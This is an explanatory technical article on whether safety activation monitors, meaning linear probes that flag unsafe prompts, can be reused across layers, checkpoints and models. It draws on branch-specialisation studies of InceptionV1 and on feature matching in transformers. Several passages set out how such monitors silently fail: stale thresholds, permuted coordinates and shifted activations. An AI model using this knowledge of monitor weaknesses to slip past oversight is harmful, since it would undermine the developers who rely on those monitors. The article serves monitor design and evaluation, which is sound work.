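# Reusing activation monitors across layers and checkpoints: what recurring feature placement supports

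## What an activation monitor reads, and when two parts of a network correspond

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs on the internal numbers of a neural network while people use the network. It raises an alarm when those numbers fit a pattern associated with something its builders want to detect, such as a request for help with violence. Unlike a text filter, which uses only the words going in and out, a monitor uses what the network computes in between. Developers train a monitor on one layer of one version of a model, so they need to know whether it will still work when the model changes or another layer is more convenient.

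Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reported that similar features appear in the same kind of convolution branch at several depths of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. If such recurrence were general, an activation monitor trained at one depth might work at another without retraining. How far the finding supports reusing a monitor this way depends on what "similar" and "same" mean, because the words can describe several different relations between two parts of a network.

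### Layers, activations and features

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. A language model has one activation per layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). A convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, has a grid of activation vectors at each layer, one for each image position. Each number in these vectors belongs to one channel.

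Most layers are made up of sub-modules. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer contains an attention block and an MLP. The attention block has several heads that move information between tokens, and the MLP transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP with many parallel MLPs, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. In InceptionV1, the sub-modules are parallel branches with filters of different sizes.

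Every sub-module in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum that passes from layer to layer. The stream has the same width at every layer, such as 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Monitors for language models usually take their input from this stream.

Single numbers in an activation are often hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents a recognisable property by a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations. A feature, then, is a direction in activation space that responds to one recognisable property. To find such directions researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes the decomposition as

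x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation, b a constant offset, dᵢ the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) the strength with which that feature is active. Bozoukov's version scores every feature in the dictionary, keeps the 32 highest and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary is sixteen times as wide as the activation, so a layer with 512 channels gets 8,192 candidate features, of which at most 32 describe any one image position.

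A feature's direction has one entry per channel, so we can measure how much of the feature lies in each sub-module. A feature's placement is the layer and sub-module that carry it, and this is usually a matter of degree. Gorton found that in one early layer of InceptionV1, the feature most concentrated in the branch with 5×5 filters had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

### From a probe to an alarm

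A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the input or of the model's behaviour from activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trains a typical one to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. It averages the residual stream at one layer over the last eight tokens of a prompt, standardises each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation over the training prompts, and fits a logistic regression. The fitted probe has a weight vector w and an offset b, and a prompt's score is w·x + b, where x is its standardised activation vector. A monitor is such a probe with an alarm threshold. The default threshold for logistic regression is zero, where the estimated probability of "unsafe" is one half.

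Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had three coordinates instead of 4,096, and training had produced w = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8) and b = −1.0. The prompt "How can I kill a person?" gives the standardised activation (2.0, 0.4, 0.5). Its score is 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 1.6, which is above zero, so the monitor flags it. "How can I kill a Python process?" gives (0.5, 0.8, 0.5) and a score of 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the monitor does not flag it. Both prompts come from XSTest, the test suite Tsatsos used. It pairs safe and unsafe requests containing the same alarming words so that a keyword detector cannot do well.

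We can't judge a monitor well from one pair of prompts. Suppose it scores four unsafe prompts at 1.6, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, and five safe ones at 0.5, −0.4, −0.8, −1.1 and −1.5. Of the 20 possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt, the unsafe prompt scores higher in 18, so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example (here, unsafe) scores higher than a random negative one (here, safe). Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1. Many papers call this AUC.

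AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a monitor in use needs one, and the same probe gives quite different protection depending on where it is set. At a threshold of zero, this monitor flags three of the four unsafe prompts (75% recall) and one in five safe prompts (a 20% false-positive rate). Operators commonly decide first how many false alarms they can tolerate, then check how much recall they can get within that limit. If they tolerate none, the threshold has to rise above 0.5 and recall drops to 50%. If they accept false alarms on one in five safe prompts, they can lower the threshold to −0.3 and catch all four unsafe prompts.

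### What retraining costs

Fitting a probe takes only a few hundred labelled examples, and running it takes a single multiplication per input. The work adds up when it has to be repeated for each new model. Each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months, a chat model and a reasoning model. A fresh probe for each successor means assembling labelled prompts, running the new model to extract its activations, fitting again, and reconsidering which layer to use. Tsatsos searched every layer for the best one, and for Llama-3.1-8B the best layer varied between 12 and 23 depending on which group of prompts he held out.

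A developer who kept the old prompts can reuse their labels if the labels describe the prompt ("this asks for something harmful"). If they describe the model's behaviour ("this answer is deceptive"), someone has to collect and label answers from the new model. Monitors built on SAE features may also need their dictionary retrained, which can require a lot of data. Gorton trained on 5 billion activations, and Bozoukov on about a billion per dictionary.

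After fitting the probe, the developer must set a threshold, measure false alarms on realistic traffic, and check that the probe beats a classifier that sees only the text. A developer who skips these steps and keeps the old monitor risks relying on a stale monitor, one whose accuracy has fallen because the model changed after the monitor was trained. A stale monitor keeps producing scores and gives no error message.

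### Placement, alignment and transfer

Three different claims can hide behind the statement that a feature "is also there" in another layer or model.

A placement claim is a claim that similar features sit in the same kind of sub-module. When this happens at several layers of one network, it is recurrence, which is what Bozoukov found. The evidence for recurrence can be informal, such as animal images that strongly activate features in the 5×5 branch at successive layers.

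Alignment means that the two features point in the same direction, which researchers measure by the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). The cosine is meaningful only if both vectors use the same coordinates in the same order and on the same scale. Scale alone can distort the comparison. Tsatsos compared the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt in a base model and in its successors. When he left the activations unscaled, the cosines within a single model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the data, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them. He rejected those figures and instead divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations.

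Transfer means applying a trained probe, without new labels, to activations from another layer, model or checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights). A monitor transfers if one fixed decision rule works in both places. That rule includes the standardisation, so it stays fixed too. Tsatsos, for example, reused the base model's means and standard deviations along with the probe's weights.

A monitor may not transfer to another layer even if the feature is in the same sub-module there, as the invented monitor above shows. If a second layer holds exactly the same information in the same sub-module, but with the first two coordinates swapped, the unsafe prompt has the activation (0.4, 2.0, 0.5) and scores −1.12. The harmless question about Python has the activation (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.11. The monitor therefore passes the unsafe prompt and flags the harmless question, although only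 the order of the coordinates has changed.

A monitor can also fail when the directions from safe to unsafe in the two layers align perfectly. Suppose every activation in the second layer shifts by (1, 0, 0.5). The direction does not change, so the cosine is 1, and the AUROC is still 0.90 because all scores rise by the same amount. But that amount is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, which puts all nine prompts above zero, so the monitor flags everything. Subtracting a new average, taken from unlabelled activations in the second layer, would fix this, but the rule would no longer be reused unchanged. Other changes can hurt the ranking too, because the cosine between two average differences does not measure how large those differences are or how widely individual prompts scatter around the averages. For example, if prompt length began to vary strongly along w, safe and unsafe scores would overlap while the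 cosine stayed the same.

A probe can also keep working despite considerable misalignment, so a large angle of rotation is weak evidence that a monitor has failed. The probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along w, so movement perpendicular to w doesn't change it. Tsatsos works out the case in which safe and unsafe activations form two round Gaussian clouds of equal spread. If the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance between the classes. At 30° the share is 87%, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would drop to about 0.87. In his measurements, the successors had rotated the direction by 17° to 35°, and the AUROC of the transferred probes on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

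A good AUROC is weak evidence that the threshold still fits. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. The layer and model were the same in both tests, so a threshold can fail on new prompts even when the probe hasn't been moved. Many reports of successful transfer give only AUROC, which leaves open whether the original threshold still works.

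### When "the corresponding part" is well defined

To say that a feature recurs in corresponding places, we need a rule for pairing the places, and sometimes the architecture provides one. A 5×5 filter covers a wider patch of the image than a 1×1 filter, so exchanging the two branches would create a different network. Attention and the MLP also differ by design, because only attention moves information between tokens. Pairing the 5×5 branch of one layer with the 5×5 branch of the next, or attention with attention, is therefore based on what these parts can compute.

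The heads within an attention block have no meaningful order, because the block sums their outputs and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Trott writes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a layer's position carries meaning, but that head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is, except in some modified architectures. If a researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 track noun phrases in one small model, there is no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same after the model is retrained from a different random start.

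The argument for experts takes one more step, because the router refers to them by number. For each expert Eᵢ the router holds a row of weights rᵢ. Given a token's activation x, it computes rᵢ·x for every expert, keeps the few highest results and turns them into mixing weights gᵢ. The layer's output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

with the sum running over the chosen experts. Now exchange experts 7 and 12, and exchange their router rows as well. The MLP that used to be number 7 receives the same router result as before under its new number, is chosen for the same tokens, and enters the sum with the same weight. The output is identical for every possible input. (If the router also has an adjustable bias for each expert, the bias has to move too.) A layer with 64 experts has 64! such numberings, more than 10⁸⁹, all computing the same function, and one can renumber each layer independently of the others.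 "Expert 7" in layer 10 and "expert 7" in layer 11 therefore share a label and nothing else that the architecture provides. An exception is the shared expert that some designs include, which processes every token without being routed to and so stands apart from its neighbours.

Parts are much easier to match between checkpoints of one model. Further training starts from the earlier weights, so layer 10 of the later checkpoint descends from layer 10 of the earlier one, and expert 7 in that layer descends from the old expert 7. A part's function may drift, but its ancestry still determines the pairing. Two models with different numbers of layers have no such pairing, so researchers often match layers by relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total. Layer 16 of 32 would then match layer 24 of 48. This is a convention, and whether the matched layers perform similar computations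 has to be tested.

| Pair | What fixes the pairing | Do coordinates match? |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 branches in two InceptionV1 layers | Filter size | No |
| Residual stream at two layers of one transformer | Position in the running sum | Yes, though the contents change |
| Head 3, or routed expert 7, in two layers | Nothing | Outputs share the residual stream; internal units do not match |
| The same layer in two checkpoints of one model | Ancestry | Yes at first; training can change how the layer uses them |
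| Layers at equal relative depth in two unrelated models | Convention | No |

The residual stream is in the table because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so coordinate 50 after layer 10 carries over into coordinate 50 after layer 11. However, in the Hugging Face implementations of Llama and Qwen that Tsatsos used, the last vector in the list of layer activations has already passed through a final normalisation step, while the earlier ones are raw. This difference is easy to miss because the last vector has the same number of coordinates as the others, but its scale is different.

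Researchers can try to pair components by behaviour when numbering does not pair them. Trott proposes comparing components by function, when they emerge in training, position, relations to other components and configuration in the space of weights. He tried this on "1-back" heads, which direct attention to the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of the Pythia language models with nine random starts each. The heads emerged at very similar points in training across random starts, and somewhat earlier in larger models. He identified them by where their attention went and ran no causal test of what they do. A developer can use this kind of match to find which head to look at, but a fixed probe would also need the two heads' internal numbers to be in the same order, which the match does not provide.

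### InceptionV1's 512 channels

A probe can easily run on the wrong input without any sign of trouble, as InceptionV1 shows. *Summit*, a 2019 paper on visualising InceptionV1, lists the network's nine branched layers as mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. Each layer has four branches: 1×1 filters, 3×3 filters, 5×5 filters, and a pooling step followed by 1×1 filters. The layer places their outputs end to end in that order, as Dive into Deep Learning's *8.4. Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)* describes, so each branch occupies its own block of channels. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the network as GoogLeNet, gives the number of channels in each branch. Adding these numbers up gives the positions in brackets.

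| Branch | mixed4a | mixed4b | mixed4c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 192 (1–192) | 160 (1–160) | 128 (1–128) |
| 3×3 | 208 (193–400) | 224 (161–384) | 256 (129–384) |
| 5×5 | 48 (401–448) | 64 (385–448) | 64 (385–448) |
| Pooling | 64 (449–512) | 64 (449–512) | 64 (449–512) |
| Total | 512 | 512 | 512 |

A probe trained on mixed4a has 512 weights and will run on mixed4b without an error, but 48 of those weights will multiply channels from a different branch. Positions 161 to 192 change from 1×1 to 3×3 filters, and positions 385 to 400 change from 3×3 to 5×5. The other 464 weights multiply channels from the right type of branch, but these are unrelated to the channels the probe was trained on. For example, position 401 is the first 5×5 channel in mixed4a and the seventeenth in mixed4b. The two 5×5 branches cannot be paired one-to-one, because mixed4a has 48 such channels and mixed4b has 64.

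The copy of the network that most interpretability researchers use differs slightly from the published design. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) notes that mixed4a in this copy has 204 channels in the 3×3 branch instead of 208. This brings the total to 508, so a probe with 512 weights would stop with an error, which is safer than running on a mismatched copy. Copies can also differ in ways that don't change the channel count. Gorton found that a widely used conversion of the network to other software had altered a normalisation layer enough to change the model's behaviour significantly, and she had to correct it before her results applied to the original.

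Mixed4b and mixed4c make a cleaner test because both have 512 channels in either version and their 5×5 branches occupy the same positions, 385 to 448. Only the 32 positions from 129 to 160 belong to different branches in the two layers. But the order of channels within a branch is arbitrary, for the same reason as the order of experts. If two channels are exchanged, together with the weights that produce them and the weights that later layers apply to them, the network computes the same function. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) makes this point for layers without branches, where a given feature is equally likely to be any neuron. In a layer with branches, a feature can still be any channel within its branch's block.

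In an example on the page introducing OpenAI Microscope, a catalogue of neuron visualisations, a researcher conjectures that channel 447 of mixed4c detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector (channel 373 of mixed4b) and a window detector (channel 237 of mixed4b). If a car probe for mixed4c had its largest weight on channel 447, applying it to mixed4b would put that weight on mixed4b's channel 447, which is also in the 5×5 branch but has no built-in connection to cars. The wheel and window detectors are in the 3×3 branch, at channel numbers to which the probe may have given no weight.

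## Testing whether the same convolution branch holds the same features at each layer

We can match InceptionV1's branches across layers by filter size, then test whether the matched branches hold the same features. Researchers first noticed branches specializing in different features in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. AlexNet's designers split its early layers into two groups of channels to train it on two GPUs, and the groups could not exchange information until after the second layer. One group developed black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle, while the other developed detectors of broad patches of colour.

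In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and her co-authors found that this division recurred when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled images. The results were much less clear in AlexNet's later layers, where they saw dozens of small clusters of neurons but could not be confident that the pattern was more than noise.

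All of these results concern features that recur across training runs at one location in the network. InceptionV1 has this property, but it doesn't obviously have the separate property of features recurring across layers.

### Colour in one layer, curves in the next

The 5×5 branch is usually the smallest in an InceptionV1 layer, which makes specialisation easy to see. In mixed3a, it has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons, and Voss and colleagues found that these include all nine of the layer's detectors that distinguish colour from black and white. In mixed3b, it has 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 that respond to curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes.

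Their statistical test compares these counts with random placement. If each of the nine colour detectors were assigned to a random channel, the chance of all nine being in the 5×5 branch would be about (32/256)⁹, or 1 in 134 million. For the curves it would be about (96/480)³⁰, or 1 in 10²¹. The researchers chose the categories after looking at the neurons, so these figures overstate the evidence, but no plausible amount of searching would explain odds this long.

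The test rules out chance but doesn't identify the cause. The 5×5 branch has both the fewest channels and the widest filters, so either could be responsible. The article argues that filter size can't be the whole explanation, because mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features, yet mixed3a's 5×5 branch has no curves and mixed3b's has no colour detectors. This is a good argument, but it is also a counterexample to recurrence across layers, because the strongest specialisations measured in InceptionV1 differ between neighbouring layers even though they are in the same kind of branch.

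### Why branches specialise

*Branch Specialization* explains the grouping of related features by a feedback loop inside the branch. As *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes, a 5×5 branch has two steps: a "bottleneck" of 1×1 filters that greatly reduces the number of channels, then the 5×5 filters. In mixed4b, according to the published design by Szegedy and colleagues, the bottleneck reduces 512 incoming channels to 24, from which the 5×5 filters build 64 outputs. During training, the bottleneck learns to compute inputs that the 5×5 filters can use, and the 5×5 filters learn features that they can build from those inputs. Related features can share the 24 channels, so they collect in one branch.

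The feedback loop operates within a single layer, because every branch in the next layer receives the outputs of all four branches. The 5×5 branch of mixed4c therefore has no exclusive connection to the 5×5 branch of mixed4b, and the loop gives no particular reason for the two to specialize in the same features.

Voss and her co-authors also suspected that branches expose a structure that ordinary layers already have. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. The strongest pattern in the connections separated colour from black-and-white, and the second seemed to be spatial frequency, meaning fine against coarse detail. This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would divide by frequency as well as colour.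 They then built a small network with four branches in its first layer, which divided into high-frequency black-and-white, mid-frequency mostly black-and-white, mid-frequency colour and low-frequency colour.

Experiments on toy networks help separate the effect of a branch's design from the effect of having branches at all. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop submission, trained networks to report both the angle and the average colour of a striped patch. One branch was convolutional, which suits angles, and the other was fully connected, which suits averages. Switching off the fully connected branch left the error on angles at 0.0074, while switching off the convolutional branch raised it to 0.337, as bad as with both switched off. Each task went to the same branch in all ten training runs.

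The same study then gave the network two identical convolutional branches and trained it to predict angle and size. The branches still specialised, although less completely. Nothing in the design determined which branch took which task, so the researchers had to name the branches by function after training. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, show how this happens when a network sums the outputs of identical branches. The gradient that trains a branch is the error of the whole network, which all branches share, multiplied by the branch's own sensitivity to its weights. Once one branch handles an input well, the shared error shrinks, so the other branches receive little gradient from that input. In an image classifier with 16 such branches, one became most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large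 birds, another about whole bodies in the same classes, and some became almost inactive.

Recurring placement is therefore plausible when a feature needs what one kind of branch is good at, since that branch has the same advantage at every layer. Otherwise, specialisation can still be strong, but which branch holds the feature is random. Specialisation also depends on the training schedule. When the toy network alternated between angle and size every ten passes through the data instead of every pass, both branches ended up contributing to both tasks.

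### Features that cross branches

Voss and her co-authors sorted neurons, which each belong to one branch, but an SAE feature can draw on all four. Gorton at first expected each feature to stay within one branch, because she thought a network short of space would build it with the smallest filter able to capture it. She therefore trained dictionaries on single branches to save computation.

She then trained a dictionary on the whole of mixed3b, and the expectation failed. Some features had almost none of their weight in the 5×5 branch, and many were spread over several branches. Curve detectors were still over-represented among the most concentrated features, which agrees with the neuron counts. The spreading makes sense under superposition because the next layer reads all the channels together, so it can use combinations that cross branches as easily as those that don't. A dictionary trained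 on a single branch would miss part of any combination that crosses branches.

How much features concentrate in a single branch also seems to vary with depth. In preliminary runs, mixed4e looked rather like mixed3b. In mixed5b, a small fraction of features were very concentrated in the 5×5 branch, and most were distributed across branches. Gorton did not identify the concentrated features in these deeper layers.

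### From poses to species

Bozoukov studied this question in mixed4a to mixed4e by training one top-k SAE on each whole layer. He sampled the ten positions with the largest activation vectors from each ImageNet image, because most positions show background and produce small vectors. He kept the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder, which reduces the number of features that never activate. He interpreted each feature by looking at photographs that activate it to different degrees and at synthetic images optimised to activate it. He then measured how much of the feature's decoder vector dᵢ lies in a given branch.

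We can check his claim of recurrence layer by layer. The table compares his descriptions of the 5×5 branch with the earlier ones from *Branch Specialization*. The last two columns show how much of a feature would fall in the branch if its weight were spread evenly over the layer, based on the published channel counts.

| Layer | Typical features in the 5×5 branch | 5×5 channels | Even share of squared norm | Even share of norm |
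|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Colour against black-and-white | 32 of 256 | 12.5% | 35% |
| mixed3b | Curves, boundaries, fur, eyes | 96 of 480 | 20.0% | 45% |
| mixed4a | Complex geometric shapes | 48 of 512 | 9.4% | 31% |
| mixed4b | Animals in particular poses and positions | 64 of 512 | 12.5% | 35% |
| mixed4c | Some poses, some general animal features | 64 of 512 | 12.5% | 35% |
| mixed4d | Animal parts, particular species | 64 of 528 | 12.1% | 35% |
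| mixed4e | Particular species | 128 of 832 | 15.4% | 39% |

The closest match is between mixed4b and mixed4c, where the branch has features in both layers for animals facing left or right or standing on one side of the picture. From mixed4b to mixed4e, the branches share only "something to do with animals", and the mixed4a branch does not fit that description. Colour features also change branch between layers. Bozoukov found them largely in the 1×1 branch in mixed4d, whereas the colour detectors in mixed3a were in the 5×5 branch.

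The shift from poses to species may have little to do with branches. Olson et al. (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that information about the hierarchy of categories increases layer by layer in DINOv2, a vision transformer without these branches. Features in any deep classifier tend to become more specific to its categories with depth. ImageNet's categories also include many animals, some as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, and sampling only the strongest positions favours foreground objects. So animal features could be common in every branch of these layers. Bozoukov does not report how many there are in the 3×3 branch, which is the most important comparison for testing his claim.

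He offers two more pieces of evidence that the 5×5 branches are related. One is a circuit, a chain of features in which each helps to produce the next. To find it, he took the activation vector most related to a feature, ablated it (removed it from the computation), found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and picked the feature closest to that vector by cosine similarity. Two mixed4b features, for animals facing left and animals facing right, led to one animal feature in mixed4c, which led to three features in mixed4d: one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The 5×5 branch contributes more than any other branch to each of these features.

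Removing a whole activation vector also removes the other features active at that image position, including any in other branches, so the effect can't be attributed to the 5×5 feature alone. We would also need to know how often the same procedure leads from a 3×3 feature to a 5×5 one. Such links between branches are quite possible, as in the conjectured car detector built from wheel and window detectors in another branch. The features in this chain also change at each step, so even a real circuit would show only that one layer's features feed the next layer's, not that they are similar. The labels are uncertain too, since the paper describes the mixed4c feature in one place as detecting animal faces and in another as detecting animals near the bottom of the image.

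His other evidence is a pair of UMAP plots, one for mixed4b and one for mixed4c. UMAP places vectors in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. In both plots the animal features of the 5×5 branch form a ring around the rest, but mixed4c has a cluster at the top that mixed4b lacks. The shape of a UMAP plot depends heavily on its settings, and a similar shape in both layers doesn't show that any particular feature in one corresponds to a feature in the other.

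### How much is 40 per cent?

Bozoukov calls the mixed4c feature in his circuit specialised because about 40% of its norm comes from the 5×5 branch. He reports shares between 40% and 60% for animal features in mixed4d. Whether these shares are large depends on how he calculated them.

A vector's squared norm is the sum of its squared entries, and its norm is the square root of that sum. Suppose a mixed4d feature has the same weight a on all 528 channels. Its squared norm is 528a², and the 64 channels of the 5×5 branch hold 64a² of that, or 12%. If we divide norms instead, the branch's share is √64/√528, or 35%. Shares of the norm don't add up to 100%. For this feature, the four branches' shares are 46%, 74%, 35% and 35%, which total 190%.

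If Bozoukov's numbers are shares of the squared norm, the mixed4d features have 3.3 to 5 times as much weight in the branch as an even spread would give. If they are shares of the norm, we have to square them first, which gives 16% to 36%, or 1.3 to 3 times the even share. The phrase "total norm" suggests the second reading, but the paper (CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, 2025) has no formula to confirm this. Bozoukov also doesn't say whether he left out negative weights, as Gorton did.

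The choice of reading matters most for the mixed4c feature. If a feature's 512 weights were independent random draws from a normal distribution, its 5×5 share of the squared norm would average 12.5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. On one reading, the mixed4c feature's share is 40%, about 13 standard deviations above that average. On the other, it is 16%, which about one random direction in twenty would reach, or roughly 400 of the dictionary's 8,192 features if their weights were random. In mixed4d, the upper part of the reported range is well above chance on either reading, but the bottom is not.

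Even this baseline is rough. If 5×5 channels tend to have larger activations than their neighbours, every feature in the layer will be weighted towards them, whatever it detects. The right comparison is therefore with the other features in the same layer.

### A test that could settle it

Bozoukov says he gives enough examples to show a trend, but not a full taxonomy. He picked the examples by hand from about 46,000 candidate features in five dictionaries, all from one trained network. He used no random baseline and trained no monitor.

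A convincing test would begin by labelling every feature automatically, something he himself proposes as a next step. The labelling program should see images from across the feature's range of activation, as in Gorton's method, because the strongest examples alone can mislead. It should not know which branch the feature lies in. With categories fixed in advance, such as "animal in a particular pose", we could then calculate for each category c, branch b and layer ℓ

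E(c, b, ℓ) = S(c, b, ℓ) − S(all, b, ℓ)

where S is the average share of squared norm that lies in branch b, taken first over the features in category c and then over all features in the layer. Subtracting the layer's own average corrects for the width of the branch and for the size of its activations. Shuffling the category labels within each layer would show how large E gets by chance. If placement recurs, E should be clearly positive for the same category and the same branch at layer after layer. A category that appears at only one depth can't count either way.

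The calculation would then have to hold across several networks trained from different random starts. It would help to train some of them with the branch widths exchanged, so that the 5×5 branch is large and the 3×3 branch is small. Filter size would explain the placement of animal poses if they stayed with the 5×5 filters, and branch width would explain it if they moved to the 3×3 branch.

For monitoring, the deciding measurement is how well a probe performs when restricted to one branch. One could train a probe to detect left-facing animals, for example, from the 64 channels of the 5×5 branch in mixed4b, and compare it with probes on 64 random channels from the rest of the layer and a probe on all 512. One would then repeat the comparison in mixed4c with new probes, because the order of channels within a branch is arbitrary. If the 5×5 branch had a consistent advantage, a developer would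 know where to look in the next layer but would still need labels there.

A probe restricted to one branch could also be much less accurate. Assume two round Gaussian clouds again, this time separated along the feature's direction, and a whole-layer probe with an AUROC of 0.90. If the branch holds 40% of the direction's norm, a probe that reads only that branch keeps 40% of the distance between the clouds, and its AUROC falls to about 0.70. If 40% is instead the share of the squared norm, the probe keeps 63% of the distance and reaches about 0.79. On either reading, the feature that Bozoukov describes as specialised in the 5×5 branch would be easier to detect from the whole layer.

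## Tracing a feature through the layers of a transformer

InceptionV1 passes information from layer to layer only through new filters, so mixed4c has to compute every feature it holds, even one that mixed4b already had. A transformer's residual stream carries earlier outputs forward, so a feature that one layer writes can still be there many layers later. Similar features at several depths can mean that several layers compute the feature, or that one layer computed it and the residual stream carried it forward unchanged. The second possibility is much weaker evidence about whether features have a consistent placement.

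### How much recurrence the residual stream produces by itself

Suppose each layer adds an update 0.3 times as long as the stream, at right angles to everything already in it. One layer then lengthens the stream by a factor of √(1 + 0.3²), or 1.04. The cosine between the activation at some layer and the activation n layers later is

cos(x₀, xₙ) = 1.09^(−n/2)

which gives 0.96 for adjacent layers and 0.65 for layers ten apart. Across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the first and last activations would still have a cosine of 0.34. Two unrelated random vectors of that model's width, 2,304 numbers, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in either direction.

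A single feature can persist better than the activation as a whole. If layer 5 writes a feature with strength 4 and no later layer writes along that direction, its strength at layer 15 is still 4. The ten layers in between don't have to compute anything to preserve it. The residual stream vector is 1.54 times as long by then, so the feature makes up a smaller share of it, but a dictionary trained at layer 15 will probably still include the feature.

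Layers also erase or strengthen what is already in the residual stream, so real updates are not all perpendicular to it. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) measured the similarity between activations at adjacent layers in the Pythia language models, using 10 million tokens, and found that it increased with model size. The researchers first subtracted each layer's average activation, which prevents a constant vector shared by all tokens from making two layers look alike.

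Researchers usually train one dictionary per layer, and when the residual stream carries a feature forward, these dictionaries tend to find it again at every layer, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains. A count of recurring features in the residual stream therefore includes many copies. The output of an attention block or an MLP, before it joins the stream, is a closer equivalent of InceptionV1's branches because the layer has just computed it. But an MLP can read a feature from the stream and write it out again, so recurrence in MLP outputs doesn't prove that each layer computes the feature independently.

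### Matching two dictionaries

Like attention heads, the features in a dictionary have no meaningful order. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treat the pairing as an assignment problem. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ(A) − d_π(i)(B)‖²

where dᵢ(A) is the direction of feature i in layer A's dictionary and d_π(i)(B) is the direction of its partner in layer B. The lengths of the vectors don't depend on the pairing, so this is the same as maximising the sum of the inner products between partners. Standard algorithms solve the problem exactly, and the method needs only the dictionaries' weights and no text.

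Because the pairing is one-to-one, a feature doesn't always get its closest match. For example, if layers A and B have two features each, the first feature in A might have inner products of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two in B, and the second might have 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing the first feature with its closest match gives a total of 1.0, while swapping the partners gives 1.6, so the algorithm swaps them. It also assigns a partner to a feature that has no real counterpart in the other layer, and the only sign of this error is a large distance between the paired vectors.

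Differences in scale also make features harder to match across layers. Gemma 2's published dictionaries treat a feature as active only when its score passes a learned threshold, and these thresholds grow with depth, as do the activations in the residual stream. Balagansky and his co-authors multiply each feature's decoder vector by its threshold and divide its encoder weights by the same number. This "folding" leaves the dictionary's output unchanged but makes the decoder vectors reflect the size of the activations. Folding improved the matches, as judged by a language model and as measured by how often paired features fired on the same tokens.

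The method was tested on Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of about 16,000 features for each layer. In about 1,600 comparisons per experiment, GPT-4o mini compared written descriptions of the matched features and labelled each pair the same, possibly the same, or different. For features matched from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually with distance but remained substantial for about five layers. Over short distances, chaining the matches between neighbouring layers worked nearly as well as matching directly, but it became worse over longer ones.

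They also tried skipping a layer by taking the features active before it and decoding them with the matched features of the next dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this reduced predictive accuracy only slightly, but it did no better than passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction unchanged. A residual stream that changes little from one layer to the next would produce both results, so the experiment is better evidence that features carry over than that each layer computes them again.

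Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and his co-authors attribute this mainly to the dictionaries. Those for layers 0 to 4 average between 59 and 141 active features per token, depending on the layer, and when the researchers chose dictionaries with more similar counts, the matched features reconstructed the next layer better. Uneven counts can't explain all the mismatches, because the dictionaries for layers 5 to 9 all average close to 70. The researchers also suggest that early features respond to several things at once, which makes a one-line description a poor guide to their meaning. Paired features in the early layers still sometimes fired together.

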